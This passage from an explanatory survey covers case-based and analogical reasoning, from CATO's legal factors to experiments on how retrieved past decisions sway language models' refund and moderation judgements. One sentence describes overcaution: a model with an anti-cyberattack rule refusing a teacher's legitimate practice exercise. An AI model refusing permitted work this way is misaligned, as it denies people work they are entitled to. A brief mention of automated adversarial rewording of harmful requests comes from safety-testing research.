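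If two groups have equal precision, the one that finds more good analogies also makes more mistakes. Suppose there are 100 good analogies to find, and people and a model both have a precision of 0.7. People with a recall of 0.3 would use 30 good analogies and about 13 bad ones, while a model that found all 100 would also use about 43 bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad analogy does. In the study, the reasoning models' bad analogies were also internally coherent, which makes them harder for a reader to spot.

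The researchers suggest that models should propose analogies and people should choose among them. This makes sense for the models with low precision, but less so for reasoning models given a hint, which were nearly as precise as people and missed far less. The study used only two stories and two problems, so it can't show how people or models would cope with a large collection of past cases, which would offer many more wrong choices.

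### From puzzles to parks

Results on the alphabet puzzles answer part of the question fairly well. The models of 2022 to 2024 depended heavily on familiar material, at least when they had to answer at once. But GPT-5.4's results make it hard to argue that language models can apply a relation only to familiar symbols in their usual order.

A letter string has very few features, and people largely agree about which ones matter. If a b c changes to a b d, then i j k could change to i j l, or to i j d if the rule is literally "replace the last letter with d". Researchers mark the first answer as correct because most people prefer it, but choosing the second does no harm.

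A council deciding about delivery robots has no such agreement. It could treat them like bicycles because they might hit someone, or like mobility scooters because they move slowly and keep to the pavement. A model that scored 100% on every puzzle here could develop either analogy without a mistake, but it would still need a reason to prefer one. That reason has to come from the purpose of the rule or the council's earlier decisions.

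## How do case-based systems decide a new case from old ones?

Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving similar solved problems and adapting their solutions. For example, a council deciding whether to allow delivery robots on a footpath can start from its earlier decisions to allow mobility scooters and ban bicycles. The cases usually come from a single subject, so a case-based program for refunds compares a damaged parcel with other damaged parcels. An analogy program might instead compare different subjects, such as heat and water.

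### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes the method as a cycle of four steps. A shop could use it to handle a claim for a tablet with a cracked screen.

1. Retrieve: the program finds the most similar past case, a cracked phone for which the shop paid because the box had arrived dented.
2. Reuse: it adapts the old solution and proposes a refund at the tablet's price.
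3. Revise: an employee checks the proposal and finds that this box wasn't dented, but the courier had recorded dropping it. The employee approves the refund and corrects the reason.
4. Retain: the program stores the corrected case, so a courier's record can support the next claim.

A nearest-neighbour classifier only copies the label of the closest examples. The typical case-based system that Aamodt and Plaza describe can also modify the old solution, and it learns from each solved case as soon as the case is stored. If nobody catches a mistake during the third step, it becomes an example for later cases.

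Some systems retrieve cases by comparing their surface descriptions, and others use general knowledge to explain why two cases match. Developers can now also put past cases in a language model's prompt and leave the comparison to the model. One early program, PROTOS, sensibly asked the user for help when a description contained a feature it didn't recognise. The user did the difficult part, explaining how the feature was connected to the program's existing categories, and PROTOS could then use the feature.

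### Arguing from past cases

Lawyers often treat cases as similar when the objects in them have nothing obvious in common. *HYPO'S legacy* (Bench-Capon, 2017) describes a line of cases in which courts accepted a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car. The connection was that all were dangerous, but not visibly so. An embedding that placed coffee urns near teapots would not capture this similarity.

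HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed in the 1980s, compares cases along dimensions that matter legally. It deals with American trade secret law, in which a company (the plaintiff) sues someone (the defendant) for misusing its confidential information. The plaintiff must show that the information was valuable and that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Defendants typically answer that they could have got the information legitimately or that they developed it themselves.

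HYPO has 13 dimensions. One is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and another ranks the plaintiff's security measures on eight levels. Others are closer to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant paid an employee to change sides. With only 33 cases, HYPO had far too few examples to train a statistical classifier, and its creators wanted to model how lawyers argue in any case. So instead of predicting a winner, it produces an argument in three steps. Bench-Capon illustrates them with a dispute about rivets, *USM Corp. v. Marson Fastener Corp.*

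- The plaintiff cites *Space Aero v. Darling*, a similar case that the plaintiff won.
- The defendant points out that USM had disclosed its secrets to outsiders, unlike the plaintiff in *Space Aero*. The defendant also cites two similar cases that defendants won.
- The plaintiff looks for differences between those two cases and its own, and for a past plaintiff who had the same weakness and still won.

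HYPO treats one precedent as closer to the new case than another only if it shares every dimension that the other shares and at least one more. *Space Aero* shares three dimensions with the rivet case, and one of the defendant's cases shares only two, but HYPO doesn't treat *Space Aero* as closer because those two aren't both among its three. This rule avoids having to decide how much each dimension matters, but it leaves many precedents that HYPO can't rank.

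### Factors and distinctions

Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven later built CATO, which teaches law students to distinguish cases. It contains 148 cases and replaces the dimensions with 26 factors. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that always favours the same side, such as "agreed not to disclose" for the plaintiff or "information reverse-engineerable" for the defendant, meaning that someone could learn the secret by examining the product. Each factor is either present or absent. A human analyst reads the facts and assigns the factors, and CATO works only with those factors.

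This makes cases easy to compare but discards detail. HYPO records how many outsiders the plaintiff told, while CATO records only whether the plaintiff told any. A plaintiff who told two people and one who told two hundred can look identical in CATO, unless the analyst decides that the second disclosure was public, which is a separate factor.

A distinction is a difference between the new case and a precedent that may justify a different outcome. It can be a factor that helped the winning side in the precedent and is missing from the new case, or a factor that favours the losing side and appears only in the new case. Other differences don't count. For example, if the plaintiff won the precedent, the defendant can't distinguish it by showing that the new plaintiff has an even stronger case.

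CATO uses a hierarchy to tell which distinctions between cases matter more than others. Factors are at the bottom, broader concerns such as "efforts to maintain secrecy" are above them, and legal issues are at the top. Suppose the winning plaintiff in a precedent had security measures and the new plaintiff doesn't. The new plaintiff can downplay this difference if they made outsiders accept confidentiality restrictions, since both measures protect a secret. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that in CATO one factor can substitute for another, or cancel it, only if the two have a common ancestor in the hierarchy. If no factor can substitute for the missing one, the defendant can emphasise the distinction.

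Professional ethics has a similar problem, because the principles in a code of ethics are abstract and the facts of a case are concrete. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, thinks it is difficult or even impossible to define such principles well enough to apply them by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case. McLaren's program SIROCCO, which deals with engineering ethics, uses these links to define principles by example. For a new case, it suggests provisions of the code and past cases that may be relevant. The meaning of a provision, such as a duty to protect public safety, thus depends on the cases in which experts have applied it. Experts have marked which details mattered in SIROCCO's examples, whereas Hart's boy in church had to work that out himself.

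### When a precedent binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides without working out whether a court has any choice. John Horty, a philosopher, proposed a precise test for this, which Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, developed further. The simplest version uses a fortiori reasoning, meaning that a reason which was good enough in a weaker case must be good enough in a stronger one. A precedent that the plaintiff won binds a new case if

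P(old) ⊆ P(new) and D(new) ⊆ D(old)

Here P is the set of factors for the plaintiff, D is the set of factors for the defendant, and ⊆ means "is contained in". So the new case must have every plaintiff factor that the precedent had, and no defendant factor that the precedent lacked. The test is reversed for precedents that the defendant won. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, proves that this test is equivalent to saying that the precedent binds when there are no distinctions.

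Suppose a plaintiff won a case even though it had revealed the information to the defendant in negotiations. The defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the plaintiff had security measures.

| Case | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Nondisclosure agreement, security measures | Disclosure in negotiations | Plaintiff won |
| New case 1 | The same, and defendant knew it was confidential | Disclosure in negotiations | Plaintiff must win |
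| New case 2 | Nondisclosure agreement, security measures | Disclosure in negotiations, reverse-engineerable | Court is free |

In the first new case, the extra factor only strengthens the plaintiff's position. In the second, the defendant has an argument that the earlier court never weighed. The court may still decide for the plaintiff, but this precedent doesn't require it to.

The number of factors on each side doesn't matter, because one factor can outweigh several. Horty and Bench-Capon add that the number depends partly on how the analyst divides up the facts.

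A single precedent leaves most unfamiliar cases open. CATO's 26 factors, 13 for each side, allow about 67 million combinations, and this precedent binds 4,096 of them. Many combinations are impossible, since a company can't both have and lack security measures, but excluding them doesn't change this conclusion.

A second version of the rule uses the court's reasons as well as the outcome, and binds more cases. Suppose the earlier court said that the nondisclosure agreement alone was enough to outweigh the disclosure in negotiations. Later courts have to respect that ranking, so a new plaintiff who has the agreement must win even without the factor for security measures. This doubles the number of combinations that the precedent binds, to 8,192. But CATO also has a factor called "no security measures", which favours the defendant. If the analyst adds it, the precedent no longer binds the court.

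Both versions assume that an extra factor for one side never hurts that side. Horty and Bench-Capon discuss an apparent exception about jogging. Wet weather is normally a reason to stay at home, but wet weather together with heat is a reason to go out. They answer that "hot and wet" is a separate, third factor. This preserves the assumption only if the analyst notices that the combination has a different effect.

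Past courts may also have contradicted each other. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a defendant won a case that was stronger for the plaintiff than one the plaintiff had won. The rule then requires a court to decide a third case for both the plaintiff and the defendant. Lawyers would ask which earlier court was higher or had decided more recently, but the factors don't include this information.

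### A method that isn't on the list

Suppose the facts are the same as in the precedent, except that the defendant rebuilt the secret by collecting the product's outputs and training a model on them. Nobody had this method in mind when they wrote CATO's list, and at least three of its factors might apply. Training the model could count as a form of reverse engineering, as an invasive technique for getting at the plaintiff's information, or as developing the product by independent research if the defendant did enough original work.

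| Factor the analyst adds | Side it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information reverse-engineered | Defendant | Court is free |
| Information independently generated | Defendant | Court is free |
| Invasive techniques | Plaintiff | Plaintiff must win |
| None | Neither | Plaintiff must win |

The analyst's choice determines whether the precedent binds, and the rule provides no guidance on it. The last row is the most worrying. If the analyst can't find a suitable factor and leaves out the method, which is the only new fact in the dispute, the new case looks exactly like the precedent and the plaintiff has to win. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list at least assigns some label to the new input.

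The analyst could add a twenty-seventh factor, "trained a model on the outputs". But every factor has to favour one side, and which side this one favours is a large part of what the parties are arguing about. If it favours the defendant, the court can use it to distinguish every earlier case that a plaintiff won, whereas if it favours the plaintiff, the court can't use it to distinguish any of them.

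Horty and Bench-Capon acknowledge this limit. They divide legal reasoning into two steps, first from facts to intermediate concepts such as factors, then from those concepts to a conclusion, and their method covers only the second. They also note that judges rarely mention factors explicitly, so someone has to work out which ones apply even in old cases. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, similarly place the details that HYPO recorded as dimensions in the first step. On their account, questions such as how many outsiders are too many come up when someone assigns the factors, before precedent constrains the court.

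A hierarchy that groups specific facts under broader factors can extend a precedent to a case whose facts look quite different. *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, by Canavotto and Horty, gives the example of two parents, Jo and Jack, deciding whether their children can have ice cream. Their daughter Emma has folded her clothes but thrown toys on the floor, and has done her homework but not paid attention in class. Jo decides that Emma behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and lets her have ice cream because home matters more. Their son Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, so Jo's decision supports giving him ice cream too.

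Max's case has no factor in common with Emma's. If Jack compares only the basic facts, he is free to refuse, because nobody has weighed making a bed against interrupting a teacher. But at the next level up, both children behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and Jo has already decided which matters more. Canavotto and Horty think Jo's decision binds Jack.

In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon argues that intermediate factors are valuable for explaining decisions but should not constrain them. He objects that in CATO these factors came from the system's builders, and that nothing suggests judges use them. Canavotto and Horty are willing to accept this for trade secrets, but they are interested in reasoning about norms more generally. The objection seems weaker when the decision-makers have agreed on the hierarchy themselves, as the two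 parents have. A company could likewise agree on the hierarchy for an AI system that applies its policy.

But someone still has to place the new fact in the hierarchy. In CATO, an intermediate concern called "questionable means" favours the plaintiff, and another, for information that the defendant obtained or could have obtained legitimately, favours the defendant. Training a model on a product's outputs could be placed under either.

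### Language models and significant distinctions

Language models could take over parts of this work, and CATO's hierarchy can be used to test them. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks with 253 problems each. One program generated pairs of cases, in which each case had four factors, and another derived the correct answers from formal rules. The models were given the factors, so they didn't have to read any facts.

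The first task was to list all the distinctions between the two cases. In the second, the model received one distinction and the hierarchy, and had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasise the distinction and whether the other side could downplay it. In the third, the model had to list every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the other side can't downplay. Its answer was correct only if the whole list matched exactly.

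In one example, the company in the precedent lost because it had no security measures. The company in the new case has none either, and has waived its confidentiality agreement, but the former employee it is suing knew that the information was confidential. That knowledge is the only distinction, and it is significant because no other fact in either case shows that the defendant had notice of confidentiality.

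All six models got every problem in the first task right. They did much worse on the third.

| Model | Second task: one distinction | Third task: all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 79% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% |
| Qwen3, non-reasoning version | 30% | 0% |

Some of this drop comes from the strict scoring. If the reasoning version of Qwen3 judged each of four distinctions in a problem as accurately as in the second task, it would get 0.787⁴, or about 38%, of the lists right. It got 34%. The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 72%, but it got only 23%. Even with eight distinctions, the most that two cases with four factors each can have, GPT-5 would get about 52%. So GPT-5 had trouble putting the steps together, unless the distinctions in the third task were harder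 to judge.

Zhang and colleagues describe one mistake by gpt-oss-120b. The new case had a factor for identical products that the precedent lacked, and the model called this a significant distinction. It missed that the precedent's factor for invasive techniques supported the same legal issue by another route through the hierarchy, so the other side could downplay the difference. The reasoning version of Qwen3 was more methodical on the same problem, though it kept repeating the definitions.

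The paper's title refers to the finding that models often wrote more reasoning when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used 45% more tokens for wrong answers than for right ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models get stuck in unproductive loops. A simpler explanation is that harder problems take longer and cause more mistakes. But Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens on its right answers in both of the harder tasks.

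All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. A newer model might write a short program to trace the hierarchy, as GPT-4 did to find letters in a scrambled alphabet. But a language model may not need to do this part. The program that computed the answers applies the rules without mistakes, so a law firm could use it to compare cases and use the language model only to read the facts, which the program can't do.

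### Do models contain the factors?

Reading the facts means recognising which factors a text describes. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for CATO's factors inside three small open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. A language model wrote nearly 7,000 short passages that each expressed at least one factor and about 900 that expressed none, and other models checked the labels. A human check of a sample of 220 passages found 98.6% agreement with the labels.

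Zhang and Ashley then trained a probe for each factor on the models' internal activations. The probes were almost perfect on passages held out from training, with an AUROC between 0.998 and 1.000 for all 26 factors in all three models.

But a classifier that used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each passage was also almost perfect. The probes may therefore have detected typical wording, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the legal idea behind it. The passages seem to make such wording easy to detect, since three of the four examples that Zhang and Ashley print for "no security measures" describe information on "a shared drive with no access controls".

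They also tried to find the factors in individual features, which are patterns of activation that another network had learned to pick out. Five well-chosen features identified the factors nearly as well as all the activations did, with an average AUROC of about 0.99, while five random ones scored between 0.53 and 0.58. In the smallest model, the best single feature for "information reverse-engineerable" was also the best for "information reverse-engineered", although the first factor is about the product and the second is about what the defendant did. A system that relied on this feature alone might treat a defendant who bribed an employee as having reverse-engineered the product, just because the product could be reverse-engineered.

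Zhang and Ashley propose a better test, in which the legal facts change but the wording stays much the same. For example, a passage might describe strict security measures taken by someone other than the plaintiff. Counting words would help little with such a passage. The case of the defendant who trained a model on a product's outputs would be an even harder test, because lawyers would have to agree on the correct factor before anyone could score an answer.

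## Do past cases make a language model's decisions more reliable?

Before a program like CATO can compare two cases, someone has to break both into factors. A language model can read the cases as they are. Several research groups have proposed guiding models with decided cases, either alongside written principles or instead of them. Cases have improved decisions in several tests. But in a November 2026 experiment on close calls, two strong models agreed with people less often when they were given cases, even correctly decided ones.

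### Building a collection of cases

AI companies usually guide their models with written principles, which can lack detail. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), OpenAI's guidance on how a model should "uphold fairness" consisted of only a few short scenarios.

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed collecting many more examples to complement such principles. Each case pairs a question that someone might ask a chatbot with people's judgements of which kinds of answer are appropriate. The paper uses legal advice as its example domain.

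1. Collect: the researchers gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of American players sells user data, runs ads and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.
2. Find out what matters: 20 legal experts in six workshops considered five types of answer, from a refusal to specific advice that cites laws, and discussed what would make each one appropriate. For the game, they wanted to know whether children play it, where the company operates and whether the advertisers also collect data.
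3. Vary: GPT-4 rewrites the question, changing one of these details at a time. The advertisers collect no data in one version, keep what they collect to themselves in another, and share it with the company in a third.
4. Judge: members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each answer would be. They can also correct cases that make no sense.

The third step makes a repository more informative than a collection of old decisions. If people's ratings change when children start playing the game and nothing else is different, the children must matter. Hart's boy in church would have found it easier to learn what to copy if his father had taken off his hat repeatedly, changing one detail each time and saying whether it was still right. Feng and colleagues described the process but did not test whether a model with such a repository makes better decisions.

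### Retrieve, select, decide

Chen and Zhang (2025) tested a method of this kind in *Case Law Grounding*. Their program first uses embeddings to retrieve the 15 past cases most similar to the new one. A language model then decides separately whether each case applies as a precedent. The final decision follows the precedents the model selected.

In one task, the model predicted whether moderators in three Reddit communities had kept or removed a comment. In the other, it predicted how two groups of people had rated the toxicity of social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. Chen and Zhang compared the results with those of a model that had only the written guidelines. Using past cases raised accuracy by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points for four of the five groups. For the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, the gain of 10.6 points was not statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect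 the method was less useful there because the community tolerates ambiguous posts.

People who followed the same steps also improved, by 16.0 to 23.3 points for the same four groups, but only when they had to follow the precedents they selected. When they read the same cases and then decided freely, they did not do significantly better than people with written rules. But in AmItheAsshole, only the people who decided freely improved significantly.

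The precedents came from the same collections of decisions as the test cases, so the method had good evidence of what each group liked and disliked, which written guidelines often leave out. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether a model can learn a community's taste, but not of whether it can handle a comment unlike any the moderators had seen.

### Adding cases to the rules

Chen and Zhang compared cases with rules, but a developer can use both. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured the effect of adding five similar past cases to a full set of written rules. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. The models had to identify which rule, if any, a post broke.

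| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Jev clearly benefited from the cases, while Laya gained little or got slightly worse on Reddit. Jev's result on the wider set is unimpressive, because half of the Reddit comments broke no rule and a program that always output "no rule broken" would score 50%.

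On that set, Jev scored higher, at 58.3%, when it had the five cases and no written rules. But it could then choose only from the rules broken in those five cases, or label the comment as breaking none. It identified the right rule for 26.5% of the violations, compared with 43.9% when it had all the rules and the cases. With the choices limited this way, a comment that is the first to break a particular rule can never get the right label.

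Past cases also helped GPT-4o classify images. In *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) asked it to detect images that broke any of 11 policies. With all the policies in the prompt, it scored 0.584 on a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.726 when the prompt contained the most relevant past cases and the reasons for each decision.

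Developers can also train a model on the cases. A model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks may refuse a teacher who wants students to attack a practice website. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained small open models to reason either from detailed safety rules or from short principles with example cases. They then tested the models with an automated method that kept rewording harmful requests to try to get a model to comply. The original Llama-3-8B complied with 44% of these requests, the version trained on detailed rules with 38%, and the version trained on cases with 30%. Reinforcement learning on case-based reasoning lowered this to 20%, and the model accepted slightly more harmless requests than before.

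The cases always came with short principles, so the brevity of the principles may explain some of the improvement. Training also seems to have been essential. Jin and colleagues tried putting the material in the original model's prompt instead of training on it. The model then complied with 78% of the reworded requests when given the detailed rules and 72% when given the cases, both much worse than with neither.

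### Ten minutes of hot water

A past case contains facts and a recorded decision, and either could influence a model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the facts and the decision separately to test the effect of each.

In the researchers' main example, a guest who booked a flat for five nights through Airbnb wants money back because the shower goes cold after about ten minutes. The guest reported the problem on the first day with a video, and stayed. The host says the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy, as the researchers paraphrase it, covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but not a minor inconvenience, so the request could be either granted or refused.

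The researchers wrote three weaker versions that the policy would not cover. In these, the shower head sprays slightly to one side, the guests used up the hot water by leaving a tap running, or they complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. They also wrote three stronger versions that it would cover, in which the host cancels the day before, there is no hot water all winter stay, or there is no running water at all. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then decided the original request six times in each of these conditions:

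| Past cases shown | Recorded decisions | Refunds approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 of 6 |
| Weaker | Denied | 0 of 6 |
| Weaker | Approved | 6 of 6 |
| Weaker | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Stronger | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

Changing only the recorded decisions between the second and third rows completely changed the outcome. The last two rows show a contrast effect. Running out of hot water looks serious compared with a crooked shower head, and the model described it as an advertised amenity that didn't function. The model called the same problem a minor inconvenience when the comparison was a flat with no water.

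Yao and colleagues repeated this with 65 refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies, including those of Steam, eBay and Southwest. They chose these requests because DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied them. DeepSeek approved 51.5% when it saw no past cases.

| Recorded decisions | Approvals after stronger cases | Approvals after weaker cases |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40.0% | 76.7% |
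| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Denied | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the records from "denied" to "approved" raised approvals by an average of 39.1 points (33.6 in one column and 44.6 in the other). Without records, approvals were about 24 points lower for the stronger cases than for the weaker ones.

The two effects work against each other when the records are correct. Three stronger requests that the company rightly approved led to an approval rate of 40.0%, lower than with no cases. When the records are wrong, the effects reinforce each other and produce the most extreme results in the table, 6.4% and 76.7%.

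Following the records can be reasonable. If a company has approved three weaker claims, then under the a fortiori rule of precedent it should approve a stronger one too. But the researchers had told the model to apply the written criteria, and a record may be a clerk's mistake.

The contrast effect might also be partly sensible. A model could infer from the approved cases what a successful request needs and see that the new one lacks it, or the severe cases could make other requests look trivial. DeepSeek's contrast effect was about the same size for requests that human annotators would approve as for those they would deny, so the experiment could not distinguish the two explanations.

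### Larger models follow the facts, not the record

Some of the stronger cases, such as the cancelled booking, fell under a different part of the policy from the original request, so the researchers wrote a second set that changed only the details relevant to the criterion in doubt. They tried both sets on six more models. In this table, a positive record effect means "approved" records raised approvals, and a negative contrast means stronger cases led to fewer approvals than weaker ones. All figures are in percentage points.

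| Model | Record effect, first set | Record effect, second set | Contrast, first set | Contrast, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

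Opus and Sol, the largest models in their respective families, showed no detectable pull towards the records, and Sol moved slightly away from them in the second set. Opposite changes can cancel out to give an average near zero. In the second set, "approved" records raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

The contrast effect appeared in all six models, and in the second set it was largest in Opus and Sol. These figures compare stronger cases with weaker ones, not with an empty prompt. The stronger cases in the second set also lowered approvals in all six models compared with a database search that returned nothing.

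Warnings reduced DeepSeek's record effect but did not eliminate it. The effect was 39.0 points in a fresh run without a warning, 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might contain errors and that the written criteria decide, and 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions. Letting the model reason before answering also reduced the effect, from 55.1 to 37.5 points in a test with fictional policies.

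A company would normally use a search program to choose the cases, so Yao and colleagues put all 780 of their cases in a database and retrieved three for each request. When they reversed every stored decision, DeepSeek's approvals shifted 24.9 points towards the wrong records. The shift was still 15.6 points after they removed the near-copies of the request being decided. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

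But correct records did not help those two models either. Three human annotators had agreed on answers to 39 of the requests. With retrieved cases and correct records, Opus matched those answers 19.7 percentage points less often than with no cases, and Sol 15.4 points less often. Sol had little room to improve, since it had matched the annotators 94.9% of the time without cases.

The experiment has limits. The researchers wrote the requests and past cases with an AI assistant, and they chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek but may not be for other models. The policy did not directly settle the answer for 35 of the 40 requests that the annotators judged, so their consensus is a reasonable but uncertain standard. Real records would contain more routine cases and fewer near-copies from either side of the policy's boundary.

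Differences in method may explain why Chen and Zhang got such good results from precedents. Their model compared the new case with one precedent at a time, and a fixed procedure combined the results. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the model was given three cases together and made the whole decision itself. Chen and Zhang also counted an answer as right if it matched the group's recorded judgement, which makes similar records useful almost by definition.

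### Arguing from cases without factors

A program can also use a language model to read the cases and leave the decision to formal rules. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried this with credit card applications. Someone lists the factors in the new application, but the old cases remain ordinary text. For each old case, a language model checks whether the new list covers everything in that case and, if so, identifies which of the listed factors the case contains.

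An argument program then builds a debate from the cases that pass the first question. An old case can defeat a less specific one with the opposite outcome. Suppose the bank once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and approved another who had a limited history and a low income but a long, stable job. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The program drops the approved case because the new applicant has neither the low income nor the stable job. Only the rejected case remains, so the program rejects the application. Under the rule of precedential constraint, the bank would be free to approve it, because the good relationship distinguishes the new applicant from the rejected one.

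This approach could help when a case raises a factor nobody had considered before. If a new dispute involves training a model on a product's outputs, an analyst can add that to the new case's list of factors. The language model can then look for it in the old texts, so nobody has to analyse all the old cases again.

The researchers tested the hybrid method with ten possible factors and compared it with asking a model to decide from all the cases in a single prompt. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the hybrid was right at least 96% of the time when the new application had all ten factors, while the better of two single prompts was right 80% of the time. When the application had only six factors, the hybrid was right 24% or 46% of the time, depending on the default outcome, and both single prompts did better.

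The language model said too often that an old case was covered. This bias causes no errors when an application has all ten factors, because such an application covers every possible old case. An application with six factors covers only about one in 16 combinations (2⁶ ÷ 2¹⁰), so most of the model's "yes" answers will be wrong. The near-perfect score therefore comes from the condition in which the answer to the hardest question is always "yes". A new case usually resembles old ones in some ways and not others, so the result with six factors is probably the better guide.

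### Who decides how a case extends?

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) raises the more basic problem that a repository of cases does not determine how a model will extend them to a new one. Someone has to know which similarities matter, a point the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made about cases and Goodman made about similarity in general. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, still agrees that cases can give meaning to a word like "justice", which a model would otherwise interpret according to its training text.

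In the repository by Feng and colleagues, experts choose which details to vary. Varying the players' ages can show whether age matters, but it can't show the importance of a detail that no expert mentioned. Relying on their choices also leaves out people who would have chosen other details. Adding enough cases to cover every possibility would not be feasible.

The hot water example illustrates the objection. A developer might include three approved refunds to mean "approve requests like these", but a model can equally interpret them as "approve only requests at least this serious", because the three cases are consistent with both readings.

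Caputo's remedy draws on Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements, in which people accept an outcome or a modest principle without agreeing on the reasons. For example, people may agree that online services should treat children differently from adults but disagree about why. Caputo would let the public choose the principles instead of having experts choose the details. A language model would generate difficult cases for each principle, and people would judge whether the principle applies and explain their answers. Where people who started from different principles reach the same result, a model could use that result as a fixed point. The public would also debate which similarities models should rely on. Caputo wrote most of the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the team that proposed the repositories.

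Defenders of cases can reply that Feng and colleagues never meant cases to replace principles, and that someone has to extend principles to new facts too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even people struggle to interpret written rules consistently. Communities can also use cases to improve their rules. In *PolicyCraft* (2024), members discuss and vote on concrete cases while they draft a policy. *Botender* (2025) generates cases that expose disagreements about how a community's chatbot should behave.

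Other systems state the rule they use to extend past cases to new ones. *CHAIRO* (2026) trains a moderation model to derive a rule from similar past cases and use it in its reasoning, so a reviewer can check the rule. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, fixes the rule in advance. On the social network X, users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. Laprevotte's program publishes a note if the evidence from the note's raters is stronger, on several measures, than the evidence for notes already published. When applied to 857,256 past notes, it selected 75.4% of the notes X had published and another 35,945 that X had not.

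This is a clear answer to Caputo, but it works because ratings are numbers that a program can compare. For a delivery robot, someone has to choose what to compare. A council that allows mobility scooters on a footpath and bans bicycles might be allowing slow vehicles, or vehicles that people need because of a disability. A model could write out either rule clearly, but a slow robot would be allowed only under the first. Caputo's public debate could settle which rule applies once somebody raises the question, but the model handling the first robot case would have to flag it.

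### Checks for a system that uses past cases

A company that wants to show a model its past decisions should first check that the model decides better with them than with the written policy alone, using requests that people have judged independently. The test should include close calls, because a test made up mostly of easy requests could miss both the model's tendency to follow past decisions and the contrast effect. For each close call, the company can show the model the same past cases with their decisions reversed, and then with the decisions removed. Yao and colleagues needed only 2,730 decisions per model for this, so a company could repeat the test whenever it changes models.

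If the records strongly influence the model, the company has to correct the mistakes in them, because a warning in the prompt is not enough. Hiding the decisions doesn't solve the problem either, because the facts of the cases still affect the outcome. Judging precedents one at a time may reduce the contrast, though nobody has tested this directly. The system should also record which cases it relied on and why, and it should be able to choose any category in the policy, even one that doesn't appear in the retrieved cases.

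A search program that always returns three cases will return them even when none is relevant. In another test by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek saw cases written for a different request under the same policy. The cases' recorded decisions no longer had a detectable effect, but stronger cases still led to 16.7 points fewer approvals than weaker ones. The search therefore needs a minimum level of similarity, below which the system shows the model no cases and refers the request to a person.

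## How well do machines apply a written rule to facts its authors did not foresee?

An early program applied "no vehicles in the park" using hand-written rules and structured descriptions of objects. It needed many definitions to get even simple cases right, and it couldn't handle Fuller's memorial truck because nothing in it distinguished a statue from an ordinary vehicle. A programmer could have added a definition of "statue", but would have had to think of the truck first.

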